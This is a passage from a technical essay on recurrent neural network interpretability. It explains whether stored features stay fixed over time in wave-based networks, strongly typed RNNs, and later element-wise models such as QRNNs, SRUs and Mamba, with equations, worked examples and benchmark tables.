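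A reader can therefore follow moving features when their route depends only on the weights and the lag, and when the network has spare capacity. The copying tasks are close to ideal because no input arrives while the network is repeating the list. In ordinary text, words keep arriving, each one changes the slopes of the tanh, and there is no fixed list length from which to build the slots. The algorithm in its current form offers little help if the route taken by the memory of one word depends on the next ten words.

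### Networks that start with a travelling wave

Karuvally and colleagues describe the shift register as a travelling wave, because a value passes from slot to slot along a row of neurons. They also found that the wave makes training easier. Early in training, the error signal was exponentially weaker for inputs that had arrived earlier. This weakening nearly stopped when the largest eigenvalue passed magnitude 1 and the waves formed. The signal still passes through one multiplication per step, but a shift preserves its size. Karuvally and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that the signal no longer has to travel back through time.

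If waves are useful, building them into a network should help. Keller, Welling and colleagues (2023), in *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning*, arranged units in rings and initialized the recurrent weights to shift activity by one place. This is the same matrix as in the three-slot register, but with more units. Each input entered a ring at a single unit. The weights between neighbours were the same all the way round, and training could change them. The comparison network started from the identity matrix, which keeps activity where it is. Both networks replaced negative values with zero instead of applying a tanh.

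In the copy task, a network received ten symbols and had to repeat them when signaled after a delay. With delays of 0, 30 and 80 steps, the wave network's error was more than 100,000 times smaller than the wave-free network's. The wave network could still copy after 480 steps, whereas the wave-free network had trouble beyond about ten, even with as many units and over 30 times as many weights. In a second task, the network had to add two marked numbers from a long series. Both networks learned to do this for series of length 400, the wave network in 1,000 training steps and the wave-free network in 30,000. Only the wave network succeeded at lengths 700 and 1,000.

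The results on images are more mixed.

| Task | Wave network | Wave-free network |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, pixels in normal order | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| Digits, pixels in scrambled order | 96.7% | 92.5% |
| Small colour photographs, followed by noise | 55.0% | 51.3% |

When pixels are in their normal order, neighbouring inputs are similar, and rough totals may be good enough. Scrambling the pixels removes that similarity, so an exact record of when each input arrived becomes more valuable. Other designs did even better on the photographs, up to 60.5%.

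Besides moving its features, the wave network has shared, local weights, which the wave-free network lacks. To separate the two factors, Keller and colleagues initialized the fully connected, wave-free network with a shift instead of the identity. This change alone cut its error on the copy task by a factor of about 50 to 30,000, depending on the delay, but the error stayed well above the wave network's. So movement accounts for a large part of the advantage, and the sparse, shared weights account for the rest. The waves are also easy to follow without searching for a special set of axes, because a plot of units against time shows them as diagonal bands that advance about one unit per step.

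### Moving a memory out of the way

A network may also move a feature to protect it. If new inputs keep arriving along the same direction as an old one, they will overwrite it, so it helps to rotate the old one until it is at a right angle to them. Quanta Magazine's *The Brain Rotates Memories to Save Them From New Sensations* (2021) describes evidence for this from Alexandra Libby and Timothy Buschman, who recorded neurons in the auditory cortex of mice as they listened to sequences of sounds. Some neurons responded in the same way to a sound and to the memory of it, while others reversed their preference.

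In a two-neuron example, one sound produces the activity (1, 1) and another produces (−1, −1). If the first neuron is stable and the second switches, the memory of the first sound becomes (1, −1). This is orthogonal to (1, 1), so playing either sound again adds nothing to a readout along (1, −1). Libby and Buschman's modelling suggested that this way of separating memories from new sounds needs the fewest neurons and the least energy. Unlike the shift register, this scheme rotates a memory once and then holds it, so a reader needs only two directions rather than a separate one for every lag.

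People may do something similar. Collin, Kempner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural codes track prior events in a narrative and predict subsequent memory for details*, scanned 40 people who watched videos of invented wedding rituals, and found that the brain represented past and current events differently. They point out that using one code for both could confuse a viewer about what is happening now.

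Artificial networks can learn to do this too. In *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables*, Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues (2021) trained networks of 100 units to remember the angles of two lines shown one after the other. Both lines entered through the same weights. The activity filled about two dimensions after the first line and about four after the second, with the two angles in nearly orthogonal planes. Between the two lines, many units changed which line they responded to, which moved the first angle into directions that the input weights barely affected. Cueva and colleagues argue that a memory generally has to move what it stores in this way whenever several inputs reach it through shared connections.

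Later work by some of the same researchers is evidence against so general a claim. In *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits*, Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues studied networks that had to remember one direction and ignore a later distractor. In 20 trained networks, changes in the units' preferences reduced the effect of new inputs on the memory to about 6% of its original strength, on average. But the researchers also built four networks by hand, two of which kept their features fixed. One blocked new inputs with a gate, and the other made the connections that sustain the memory much stronger than those from the input. Both did about as well as the trained networks. The gate does the same job as the closed write gate of the LSTM's number units. A mixture of gating and reversed preferences best fitted recordings from a visual area of the macaque brain.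 Rotation is therefore one way to protect a memory, but a network with good gates may not need it.

### Circles that carry no memory

Much of the evidence for rotation in the brain comes from plots, which can mislead. In 2012 Churchland and colleagues reported that activity in the motor cortex of monkeys rotates during reaching movements, using a method that searches for the planes in which the activity rotates most. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics* (2019) and found that the neurons reached their peaks in roughly the same order whatever movement the monkey made.

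They then simulated 218 neurons that had nothing to do with movement. Each neuron produced one bump of activity, a millisecond after the neuron before it, with a random height in each of 108 conditions. The same method found neat circles if the simulation varied the starting time between conditions or the analysis skipped subtracting the average response. The circles disappeared when all the neurons peaked together. In *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024) found wave patterns in all 59 recordings they examined and concluded that rotations and travelling waves are usually the same phenomenon. They also showed that flattening activity onto two dimensions can distort a path enough that it seems to turn the other way.

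A shift register is both a rotation and a wave, so the equivalence of the two doesn't count against it. But a circle alone doesn't show that the wave carries information. In the simulation by Lebedev and colleagues, the height of one neuron's bump was unrelated to the height of the next, so no information passed along the row. In a register, the value in slot 3 at one step is the value in slot 2 at the next, so across many trials the content read from the early neurons should predict the content read from the late ones. Artificial networks allow a stronger test, because a researcher can change the value in one slot and check whether the change appears in the next slot one step later.

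## Which network designs keep features fixed?

An LSTM can store whether a subject is singular or plural in one cell for many words, but only if training sets the gates to preserve it. To guarantee fixed features, a design must limit how the network can change its old state, whatever weights it learns. By 2016, several designs restricted part of the update. Balduzzi and Ghifary call these "weakly typed" and their own networks, which restrict the whole update, "strongly typed".

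### Partial remedies

One restriction is to make the recurrent matrix symmetric, so each multiplication scales the state along the same perpendicular axes. The type rules allow negative scaling factors, which can make a stored value change sign at every step. The squashing function can also change a stored feature's direction, because it acts on each unit separately and these axes usually run across several units.

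Symmetry also limits what a network can remember. *Dynamical Systems as Temporal Feature Spaces* (2019) analyses stable linear networks that receive one number per step. If the matrix is symmetric, each mode weights past inputs by $1, \lambda, \lambda^2, \dots$ with a real $\lambda$, so the weights either decay smoothly or alternate in sign as they decay. The paper calls this "quite limiting" and cites earlier work in which symmetric networks did worse on memory tasks. A symmetric network cannot implement the three-slot shift register, for example, because two of the register's eigenvalues are complex.

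As *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* points out, an element-wise recurrence with real weights implicitly assumes a symmetric matrix. In a linear network the two restrictions are nearly the same, since describing the state along the symmetric matrix's own axes turns $V$ into a list of scaling factors. (Strictly, the element-wise network also covers nonsymmetric matrices that have a full set of real eigenvectors.)

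The LSTM updates its memory cell element by element, with gates that change from word to word, but content can still pass between elements through the matrices in the gates and the candidate. The GRU's reset gate gives weaker protection, because it can only remove some of the old content before a matrix mixes the rest.

Mikolov, Joulin and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Longer Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, added a second, slower memory $s_t$ to a vanilla network:

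$$
\begin{aligned}
s_t &= \alpha\, s_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, B x_t\\
h_t &= \sigma(V h_{t-1} + C s_t + W x_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

"Learning Longer Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks" adds slow "context" units that keep a fraction $\alpha$ of their value at each step. It sets $\alpha$ to 0.95, so a word's contribution to these units halves in about 13.5 steps. All context units decay at the same rate, so every direction in their state space stays fixed, including directions that combine several units. The ordinary units receive input from the context units but send none back. On the Penn Treebank, adding 40 context units to 100 ordinary units cut test perplexity from 129 to 115, the same as an LSTM with 100 cells.

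The ordinary units still have an unrestricted matrix $V$, and the network relied on them. In a separate test with an output layer that needed less computation, a network with only 140 context units scored 334 (lower is better), while one with 140 ordinary units scored 140. Context units that share a single decay rate record roughly which words came recently, but little about their order. When Mikolov and colleagues let each context unit learn its own decay rate, the score improved to 147. An element-wise memory could therefore come close to a full matrix on this data, provided its units decayed at different rates.

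A fourth remedy restricts the weights only at the start of training. Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015), in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, initialized $V$ to the identity matrix and $b$ to zero, and used ReLU in place of tanh. Before training, the network copies its old state, adds the new input and replaces negative values with zero. After training, it classified handwritten digits, read one pixel at a time, with 3% error, compared with 34% for a lightly tuned LSTM.

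Training can move the recurrent matrix $V$ anywhere after it starts as the identity, and Le and colleagues report accuracies but not how far the matrices moved. On speech, starting from the identity made training slow and sometimes unstable. They suspected that the network kept adding up nearly identical neighbouring sounds and had trouble forgetting them, so they started from 0.01 times the identity instead. *Improving performance of recurrent neural network with relu nonlinearity* (2015) also restricted only the starting values, using a normalised symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive. On a video benchmark, this network reached 75.2%, while the better of two identity-initialised networks reached 67%.

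### Three strongly typed networks

*Strongly-Typed Recurrent Neural Networks* removes every matrix that acts on the old state. The simplest design, the T-RNN, replaces the vanilla update with three lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= W x_t\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + b)\\
h_t &= f_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - f_t) \odot z_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The T-RNN has two matrices, like the vanilla network, but both take the current word as input. When the word is "dogs", $W$ computes the word's features $z_t$, and $W_f$ computes how much of its old value each unit keeps.

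The T-LSTM follows the simplified LSTM that Balduzzi and Ghifary use for comparison, but its matrices $U$ multiply the previous input, $x_{t-1}$, while the LSTM's matrices $V$ multiply the previous hidden state.

| Classical LSTM | T-LSTM |
|---|---|
| $\tilde c_t = \tanh(V_c h_{t-1} + W_c x_t + b_c)$ | $z_t = U_z x_{t-1} + W_z x_t + b_z$ |
| $f_t = \sigma(V_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t + b_f)$ | $f_t = \sigma(U_f x_{t-1} + W_f x_t + b_f)$ |
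| $o_t = \tanh(V_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t + b_o)$ | $o_t = \tanh(U_o x_{t-1} + W_o x_t + b_o)$ |
| $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + (1-f_t) \odot \tilde c_t$ | $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + (1-f_t) \odot z_t$ |
| $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$ | $h_t = o_t \odot c_t$ |

Besides replacing $h_{t-1}$, the T-LSTM drops the tanh from the candidate and from the cell's output. The GRU changes in a similar way:

| Classical GRU | T-GRU |
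|---|---|
| $r_t = \sigma(V_r h_{t-1} + W_r x_t + b_r)$ | $z_t = U_z x_{t-1} + W_z x_t + b_z$ |
| $f_t = \sigma(V_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t + b_f)$ | $f_t = \sigma(U_f x_{t-1} + W_f x_t + b_f)$ |
| $\tilde h_t = \tanh(V_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + W_h x_t + b_h)$ | $o_t = \tanh(U_o x_{t-1} + W_o x_t + b_o)$ |
| $h_t = f_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1-f_t) \odot \tilde h_t$ | $h_t = f_t \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot o_t$ |

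The T-GRU needs no reset gate because its candidate doesn't depend on the previous state. It instead multiplies the candidate by $z_t$, a second feature of the input.

### Learnware and firmware

Balduzzi and Ghifary take a second idea from functional programming, a style of programming built on functions whose results depend only on their arguments. They split each network into "learnware", which contains all the learned numbers and receives only inputs, and "firmware", which updates the state and contains no learned numbers. For the T-GRU, the learnware computes $f_t$, $z_t$ and $o_t$ from $x_{t-1}$ and $x_t$. The firmware is one small formula, which every unit applies to its own values:

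$$\varphi(f, z, o;\, h) = f h + z o$$

The cell update in a classical LSTM also has no learned parameters, but its learned gates still depend on the previous hidden state, $h_{t-1}$.

A practical benefit is that the network can compute the gates for a whole sentence before its first state update. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) later removed the previous state and the tanh from LSTMs and GRUs for this reason. The speedup in 2016 was modest. On a single graphics card, the T-LSTM trained about 1.6 times as fast as the LSTM, and the T-GRU about 1.4 times as fast as the GRU.

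The drawback of a one-layer T-LSTM is that its gates can't respond to what the network has stored. In the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied, unit 1150 kept the number units' write gates shut until the verb arrived. In a one-layer T-LSTM, the gates at "tree" depend only on "the tree", whether or not an earlier subject still needs a verb. A second layer can recover some of this control because its inputs are the first layer's outputs, which depend on earlier words.

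### The state as a weighted average

Theorem 1 of the paper describes what a strongly typed state contains. To derive it for the T-RNN, start from a state of zeros and substitute the update into itself. The feature $z_s$ enters with a factor $1 - f_s$, and each later step multiplies it by that step's gate:

$$h_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} p_{t,s} \odot z_s, \qquad p_{t,s} = (1 - f_s) \odot f_{s+1} \odot f_{s+2} \odot \cdots \odot f_t$$

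Suppose one unit receives the features 2, −1 and 4, and its gates are 0, 0.8 and 0.5.

| Step | Feature | Gate | New state | Weight at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.7 | 0.5 |

In this example the weights sum to 1, and $0.4 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 4 = 2.7$, which matches the final state. In general the weights sum to $1 - f_1 f_2 \cdots f_t$, because neighbouring terms in the sum cancel. The remaining $f_1 f_2 \cdots f_t$ is the weight on the initial state. Theorem 1 treats the weights as a probability distribution over time steps, which is exact only if the first gate is 0 or the initial state counts as one of the items.

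In a strongly-typed RNN (T-RNN), unit 1 takes the dot product of each word's vector with the first row of $W$. A word's age affects only how much weight that dot product gets in the unit's average, so the unit's feature stays fixed. Each unit has its own gates, so one can average over the last two words while another averages over the whole sentence.

The T-LSTM's cell is a weighted average of the same kind, except that each feature comes from a pair of neighbouring words. Balduzzi and Ghifary describe these networks as convolutions (the same small pattern-matcher applied at every position) followed by an average whose weights depend on the input. The T-GRU computes a weighted sum instead:

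$$h_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} F_s \odot z_s \odot o_s, \qquad F_t = 1, \quad F_s = f_{s+1} \odot F_{s+1}$$

(The paper prints $f_s$ in the last formula, but the update rule gives $f_{s+1}$.) If the products $z_s o_s$ are 2, −1 and 4, with the same gates as before, the T-GRU's state is $0.4 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-1) + 4 = 4.3$. This is larger than any of the three products, whereas an average always stays within their range.

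Peng, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Recurrences*, interpret the same sum another way. Each T-RNN unit is equivalent to a machine with two states, "nothing found yet" and "found". The machine stays in the first state for any number of words, moves to the second at some word $s$ with score $(1-f_s)z_s$, and multiplies that score by the gate of every later word. The unit's value is the sum of the scores for all possible choices of $s$. Each unit is thus a soft detector for a one-word pattern. T-LSTMs and T-GRUs are equivalent to similar machines with more states, because their gates depend on two words.

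### What stays fixed

The guarantee covers only individual units, so a direction that spans several units can still change. Suppose a T-RNN writes grammatical number along (1, 1) and tense along (1, −1), and the gates of its two units stay at 0.9 and 0.3. After two steps, number lies along (0.81, 0.09) and tense along (0.81, −0.09), so the angle between them has shrunk from 90 degrees to about 13. The direction that reads number without picking up tense moves from (1, 1) to (1, 3) and then to (1, 9). The context units of Mikolov and colleagues avoid this by sharing one decay rate, but they can't forget different things at different speeds.

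A T-RNN rules out some of the worst behaviour because a value never moves to another unit and, since the gates are positive, never changes sign. A linear probe for a feature that occupies one unit therefore works at every lag until the value has faded too far. The unit's pattern may still not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

In a T-LSTM, features stay fixed in the cell $c_t$ but not in the exposed state $h_t$. The output gate is a tanh, so it ranges from −1 to 1. A cell value of 0.8 appears in $h_t$ as 0.4 when the gate is 0.5 and as −0.4 when the gate is −0.5. The gate's sign depends on the two most recent words, so the cell is the better place to look for stable features.

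### Why gradients do not explode

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. In a vanilla network, the gradient for an old input passes through $V$ once per step. Pascanu and colleagues showed that, without $\sigma$, it can explode only if the largest eigenvalue of $V$ has a magnitude above 1. In a T-RNN, the effect of an old state on a later one involves only gates:

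$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_s} = \mathrm{diag}(f_{s+1} \odot f_{s+2} \odot \cdots \odot f_t)$$

Every entry is a product of numbers between 0 and 1, so a small change to the old state can't grow.

The gradients for the learned weights are also limited. The state is a weighted average of the features $Wx_s$, so its derivative with respect to an entry of $W$ is the same weighted average of the matching input coordinate. That can't exceed the largest value the coordinate takes. For the gates, a small change to the number that enters the logistic function at step $s$ changes the final state at the rate

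$$f_s \odot p_{t,s} \odot (h_{s-1} - z_s)$$

The weights $p_{t,s}$ sum to at most 1, so the total over all steps can't exceed the largest gap between an old state and a new feature, times the size of the inputs, however long the text is. The same argument applies to the T-LSTM because its output gate only multiplies the result by a number between −1 and 1.

Balduzzi and Ghifary say only that the T-GRU's gradients behaved well in practice. If every step adds the same amount $u$ and the gate stays at $f$, the T-GRU's state approaches $u/(1-f)$, which is $10u$ for a gate of 0.9 and $100u$ for a gate of 0.99. Its sensitivity to the gate's input approaches $uf/(1-f)$, which grows from $9u$ to $99u$. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) describes a general effect of this kind, the "curse of memory". The longer a network retains information, the more sensitive its state becomes to small changes in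 the recurrent weights, even when its dynamics are stable. In the T-RNN and T-LSTM, the factor $1-f_t$ prevents this version of the problem by reducing what each step adds when the gate keeps more of the old state.

Gradients can still vanish in networks with input-only gates. *The RNN Homunculus* (2026) examines later networks of this kind and shows that if a unit's gates never exceed 0.9, for example, the gradient shrinks by at least 10% per step. After 100 steps, less than 0.003% of it is left, so gates early in a long text learn poorly.

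An ICML reviewer had hoped to see experimental evidence of better gradients, but the published paper reports one comparison, without figures. Training usually includes clipping, which reduces gradients that become too large. When Balduzzi and Ghifary removed clipping, the LSTM's gradients exploded and the network became unusable. The T-LSTM's gradients stayed well-behaved, but its test performance without clipping wasn't competitive.

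### Does Theorem 3 make up for the lost connections?

With enough units, a vanilla network can approximate any continuous rule for computing the next state from the old state and the input. A strongly typed network is more limited, and Theorem 3 is meant to show that the limits are mild. It concerns a minimal design, the T-MR, in which $\rho$ stands for ReLU:

$$h_t = \rho(a \odot h_{t-1} + W x_t + b)$$

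According to the theorem, this network can approximate any set of continuous "binary" functions on features, meaning functions of two numbers. In the proof, one number is a stored value $h$ and the other is a new feature $z$. A weighted sum of terms such as $\rho(a_j h + z + b_j)$, with suitable constants, can approximate any continuous function $g(h, z)$, at least over a limited range. Each unit of the T-MR computes one term, and the next layer can add them.

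The problem arises at the next step. For example, $g(h, z) = |h - z|$ is the sum of $\rho(h - z)$ and $\rho(z - h)$. Suppose each term has its own unit, and both units start with the stored value 3.

| Input | Unit 1: $\rho(h_1 - z)$ | Unit 2: $\rho(z - h_2)$ | Sum of units | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z = 1$ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $z = 5$ | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The first answer is right. For the second to be right, both units would need to contain 2, the result of the first step, but they contain 2 and 0. The sum exists only in the next layer, and no connection carries it back to these units. A vanilla network with ReLU gets every step right if its recurrent matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so that each unit uses the sum of both. Strong typing forbids these connections between units. Theorem 3 therefore shows what a layer can output after one update, given a suitable state.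 It doesn't show that the layer can use the approximated function as its next state, which repeated computation requires.

Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Independently Recurrent Neural Network (IndRNN)*, proposed the same update as the T-MR and tried to relate it to the classical network. With no nonlinearity, they put an ordinary layer with an invertible matrix $M$ on top of an element-wise recurrence with weights $u$. The outputs then follow a classical recurrence with

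$$V = M\, \mathrm{diag}(u)\, M^{-1}$$

Li and colleagues conclude that two such layers can represent essentially any linear recurrent network. But if $u$ and $M$ are real, every eigenvalue of $V$ is real. The quarter turn has eigenvalues $i$ and $-i$, so it can't be written in this form, even after small adjustments to its entries. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship to nonlinear classical networks has yet to be worked out.

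A quasi-recurrent network (QRNN) is roughly a T-LSTM with a separate write gate. In *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) study an idealised QRNN whose gates are either fully open or fully shut. They prove that a one-layer version cannot tell whether a string begins with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, whatever comes after. This holds however powerful the layers that read its final state are.

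The strings "aabbaab" and "aaabbab" show the difficulty. The first qualifies because it begins with "aabb", and the second doesn't, yet both contain the same letters and the same pairs of neighbouring letters, equally often. If the gates depend only on the last two letters, a running total receives the same additions in a different order and ends at the same value. Erasing the total partway doesn't help in general, because adding the same long ending to both strings can trigger the same erasures. An LSTM succeeds because its gates can also depend on the total, so it can record that the count has returned to zero before further letters change it. Merrill and colleagues also show that a second QRNN layer is enough.

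Adding layers doesn't remove every limit on what a recurrent network can compute. *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026) shows that a single layer that multiplies inputs by hidden states can compute some state-tracking functions that deep networks cannot if their nonlinearities are only between layers.

### The 2016 experiments

Balduzzi and Ghifary tested their networks on two text-prediction tasks. In the first, a network read *War and Peace*, about 3.26 million characters, and predicted each next character. Every network had as many parameters as a one-layer LSTM with either 64 or 256 cells, so networks with more layers had fewer units in each. Only the larger ones used dropout. These are the test losses of the larger networks (lower is better):

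| Network | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN | 1.274 | 1.254 | 1.273 |
| T-RNN | 1.398 | 1.276 | 1.266 |
| LSTM | 1.251 | 1.193 | 1.213 |
| T-LSTM | 1.273 | 1.189 | 1.198 |
| GRU | 1.226 | 1.214 | 1.227 |
| T-GRU | 1.296 | 1.240 | 1.212 |

Across both sizes, the strongly typed network had lower training loss in ten of the twelve comparisons with two or three layers, but in only one of the six with a single layer. We would expect this if a second layer makes up for gates that can't read the state. The paper suggests that lower training error may reflect greater representational power. Easier training would also explain the lower error, and that explanation fits better with the limits above.

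The second task was to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, which has 929,000 training words. The small networks had as many parameters as two LSTM layers of 200 cells each and used no dropout. The medium networks had as many parameters as two LSTM layers of 650 cells each and used dropout.

| Network | Training perplexity | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Small vanilla RNN | 416.50 | 432.01 |
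| Small T-RNN | 58.66 | 169.33 |
| Small LSTM | 36.72 | 117.25 |
| Small T-LSTM | 28.15 | 200.39 |
| Small GRU | 31.14 | 173.27 |
| Small T-GRU | 28.57 | 195.82 |
| Medium LSTM | 48.45 | 82.70 |
| Medium T-LSTM | 50.21 | 82.71 |
| Medium LSTM, 3 layers | 71.76 | 97.87 |
| Medium T-LSTM, 3 layers | 51.45 | 81.52 |
| Medium GRU | 65.80 | 93.44 |
| Medium T-GRU | 55.31 | 113.85 |

Without dropout, the T-LSTM fitted the training text better than the LSTM but did far worse on new text, scoring 200.39 against the LSTM's 117.25. With dropout, their scores were almost identical, at 82.71 for the T-LSTM and 82.70 for the LSTM. The LSTM's score came from an earlier paper by Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, whose settings Balduzzi and Ghifary copied almost exactly. The T-GRU still did much worse than the GRU, possibly because it needed more regularisation.

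The vanilla network's score of 432 is a sign that training failed. Mikolov and colleagues reached 129 on the same corpus with a 100-unit vanilla network, and 141 by counting short word sequences. The small T-RNN's 169 therefore beats only a very weak baseline. The three-layer LSTM also looks poorly trained, since it scored 97.87 while the two-layer LSTM scored 82.70. The three-layer T-LSTM's large lead over it is therefore weak evidence that the T-LSTM is better.

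All the Penn Treebank scores come from single runs, so a gap of 0.01 means only that the networks performed about equally well. Balduzzi and Ghifary call the experiments inconclusive and point out that their settings favoured classical networks. One reviewer wanted tests on speech and on a corpus of a billion words. Later results make the T-LSTM's parity with the LSTM more believable. Peng and colleagues trained two-layer networks with essentially the T-RNN's update and reached a test perplexity of 69.2 with 10 million parameters, compared with a published score of 71.4 for an LSTM with 24 million. They note, though, that careful, compute-intensive tuning can make LSTMs much better.

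Balduzzi and Ghifary did not measure interpretability in any of their 2016 experiments. They fitted no probes, plotted no units and didn't check whether a fact can still be read along the same direction at later time steps. They base their claim that strongly typed features are easier to understand on Theorem 1, which guarantees that a unit always matches the same pattern but not that a person can understand the pattern.

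## Did later networks adopt fixed features, and are they easier to read?

Element-wise recurrence became common after 2016, mainly because it is fast, and fixed features were a by-product. Like the strongly typed networks, a layer without a recurrent matrix can do its large multiplications for a whole text at once, so only a quick update of each coordinate has to be done step by step.

### One update, several networks

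Most of these networks share one update rule:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t$$

The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ work as in the LSTM, and $z_t$ is the new content. The 2016 and 2017 designs define these three terms as follows.

| Network | Kept, $f_t$ | Written, $i_t$ | Content, $z_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-RNN | $\sigma(W_f x_t + b)$ | $1 - f_t$ | $W x_t$ |
| Quasi-recurrent network | Logistic function of a weighted sum of the last few inputs | $1 - f_t$ or a separate gate | tanh of another such sum |
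| Simple recurrent unit, first version | $\sigma(W_f x_t + b_f)$ | $1 - f_t$ | $W x_t$ |
| Simple recurrent unit, later version | $\sigma(W_f x_t + v_f \odot c_{t-1} + b_f)$ | $1 - f_t$ | $W x_t$ |
| Recurrent additive network | Gate computed from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ | Separate gate of the same kind | $W x_t$ |

Bradbury, Merity and colleagues (2016) had a different motivation from the work on strong typing, but they note in *Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks* that every strongly typed network is also quasi-recurrent. A T-RNN is a quasi-recurrent network that looks at one input at a time and leaves out the tanh on the content. The T-LSTM and T-GRU also leave out this tanh, but they look at two inputs at a time and use tanh instead of the logistic function for the output gate. Not every quasi-recurrent network is strongly typed, because those with attention or skip connections break the typing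 rules.

A quasi-recurrent layer ran up to 16 times as fast as an LSTM layer on long sequences in small batches, but only 1.3 times as fast in large ones. On the Penn Treebank, a two-layer quasi-recurrent network reached a test perplexity of 79.9, against 82.0 for an LSTM of about the same size. Randomly setting some forget gates to 1 at each step lowered the perplexity to 78.3. This preserves stored values, whereas ordinary dropout erases them.

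*Simple recurrent units* are simpler still. *Simple Recurrent Units for Highly Parallelizable Recurrence* (2017) reports that they ran 5 to 9 times as fast as LSTMs on text classification. On a standard set of questions about Wikipedia articles, they gave the exact answer 71.4% of the time, 1.9 percentage points more than LSTMs. The first version, whose equations appear in *FastFusionNet* (2019), computes its gates from the current input alone. In the later version, each gate also depends on the previous value stored in its own unit, but still nothing passes between units.

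The designers mention Balduzzi and Ghifary only in a remark on the capacity of simplified networks, and one part of their design breaks the typing rules. The layer outputs $r_t \odot c_t + (1 - r_t) \odot x_t$, where $r_t$ is another gate. This adds unit 17 of the state to entry 17 of the raw input, which is like adding joules to volts, because the matrix $W$ has turned the input into different features before storing it. The features in the state itself stay fixed.

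In *Recurrent Additive Networks* (2017), Lee, Levy and Zettlemoyer kept more of the LSTM. The gates depend on the previous output through full matrices, but the content added to the state is a linear function of the current input. Lee et al. prove that this makes the state a weighted sum of the inputs, with the gates affecting only the weights. These networks did about as well as LSTMs on language modelling.

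### From diagonal state-space models to Mamba

State-space models use a similar update, derived from the mathematics of continuous signals. S4, an influential early model, applied the same learned linear update at every step. Rochau notes that if that update has a full set of eigenvectors, one change of axes makes it diagonal. Successors such as S4D and S5 worked with the diagonal form directly, again partly for speed. To process a text in parallel, the model has to multiply the updates of neighbouring steps. For a state with 1,000 coordinates, each product takes about a billion multiplications with full matrices and 1,000 with diagonal ones.

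A diagonal update does not by itself keep features fixed. S4D and S5 generally use complex multipliers, which turn pairs of real coordinates. Mamba (2023), in the form used for language, has real, positive multipliers that depend on the input. Its update, as *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) gives it, is

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^{\mathsf{T}} h_t$$

The model keeps a small vector $h_t$ for each channel (one coordinate of the layer's input). The diagonal matrix $A$ holds a fixed negative number for each coordinate of $h_t$. The layer computes a positive number $\Delta_t$, a write direction $B_t$ and a read direction $C_t$ from the current input. In the common notation, $f_t$ is $e^{\Delta_t A}$, $i_t$ is $\Delta_t B_t$ and $z_t$ is $x_t$. A coordinate with $-1$ in $A$ keeps 99% of its value when $\Delta_t$ is 0.01 but only 5% when $\Delta_t$ is 3.

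A Mamba coordinate therefore never changes sign through its own decay and never receives content from another coordinate. But as in the T-RNN, a feature that spans several coordinates can still change direction, depending on which tokens follow it. Suppose two coordinates have values of $-1$ and $-0.1$ in $A$, and the model writes a feature along (1, 1). One token with $\Delta_t = 2$ changes it to (0.14, 0.82), while one with $\Delta_t = 0.1$ changes it only to (0.90, 0.99).

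Mamba-2 (2024) solves this problem within each head, a group of channels that share one gate. It multiplies every coordinate in the head by the same number, so a feature along (1, 1) keeps its direction as it fades. As a result, *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) treats the head as the natural unit of analysis in Mamba-2 and the channel as the natural unit in the original Mamba. Of all the models here, Mamba-2 comes closest to what Balduzzi and Ghifary asked for, although Mamba-3 has since reintroduced rotation.

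### How much does an LSTM need its matrices?

Faster designs differ from LSTMs in several ways at once, so their success doesn't show what the matrices in an LSTM contribute. Levy, Lee and colleagues removed parts of the LSTM one at a time in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (2018). Their main change replaces the candidate $\tilde c_t = \tanh(V_c h_{t-1} + W_c x_t + b_c)$ with $W_c x_t$. The gates still depend on the previous state through full matrices. Another version also computes the gates from the current word alone, which makes the whole recurrence element-wise.

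They tested each version on predicting words in the Penn Treebank, on two question-answering systems, on finding the grammatical structure of sentences and on English-to-German translation. Lower is better for perplexity, and higher is better for the other scores.

| Version | Perplexity, medium network | Perplexity, large network | Questions (F1, two systems) | Parsing (labelled accuracy) | Translation (BLEU) |
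|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 83.9 | 78.8 | 77.5, 78.2 | 88.05 | 38.19 |
| Content from the current word only | 80.5 | 76.0 | 78.2, 77.2 | 88.49 | 37.84 |
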